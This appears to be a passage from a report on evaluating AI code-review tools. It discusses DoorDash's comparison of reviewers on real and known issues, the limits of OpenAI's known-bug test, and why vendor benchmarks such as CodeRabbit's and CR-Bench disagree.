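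The delivery company DoorDash makes the same objection to judging its own code reviewer by how often developers accept its comments, and adds that developers are often wrong about individual comments. When its engineers labelled findings on old pull requests, they missed valid issues and accepted weak claims. DoorDash therefore compared their labels with a model judge's and had people settle the disagreements. On 105 pull requests, 82% of the findings were real both for its production reviewer (504 of 611) and for GPT-5.5 (2026) working alone (164 of 200). Acceptance rates could have made the two look equally good, even though the production reviewer found about three times as many real issues.

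DoorDash's production reviewer, which combines Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 (both 2026), found 53.6% of the known issues, weighted by severity, compared with 30.7% for GPT-5.5. The two found almost the same share of high and critical issues (52.8% and 51.7%), so most of the production reviewer's lead came from less serious ones. It also cost five times as much, at $3.91 per pull request. These are DoorDash's figures for its own product, and the true catch rates must be lower, since the list of known issues leaves out any that nobody found.

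Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in OpenAI's test of its reviewer on known bugs, which includes only issues that people had already identified. They also report fewer cases in which accepted code later needed a bug fix, which is closer to what a company wants to know, but they give no numbers. Other changes at OpenAI during the same period could have caused the drop. A company could get a clearer answer by switching the reviewer on for a random half of its pull requests and counting the later fixes in each half.

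### Why vendors' benchmarks disagree

Companies that sell code reviewers also publish benchmarks, which are more useful as leads than as evidence. Their results can disagree even if every company reports them accurately, because each company chooses its own pull requests, decides what counts as finding a bug and picks the settings for its rivals. A company that plants bugs will probably report higher catch rates than one that traces real bugs back from later fixes, given how much more easily judges caught mutants in Mahmud's chip designs. Scoring matters at least as much. In CR-Bench, the same comments by GPT-5.2 were 3.6% right by one measure and 84% useful by another. The test sets can also be tiny. CodeRabbit's *GPT-5 Codex* (2025) reports that the model's comments were about 35% more precise than GPT-5's on the company's own "hard 25 PR set". With one bug in each of 25 pull requests,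 a catch rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 19 points. CodeRabbit had earlier called GPT-5 a generational leap based on its benchmarking, but after the model was released to more customers, they found its reviews too pedantic.
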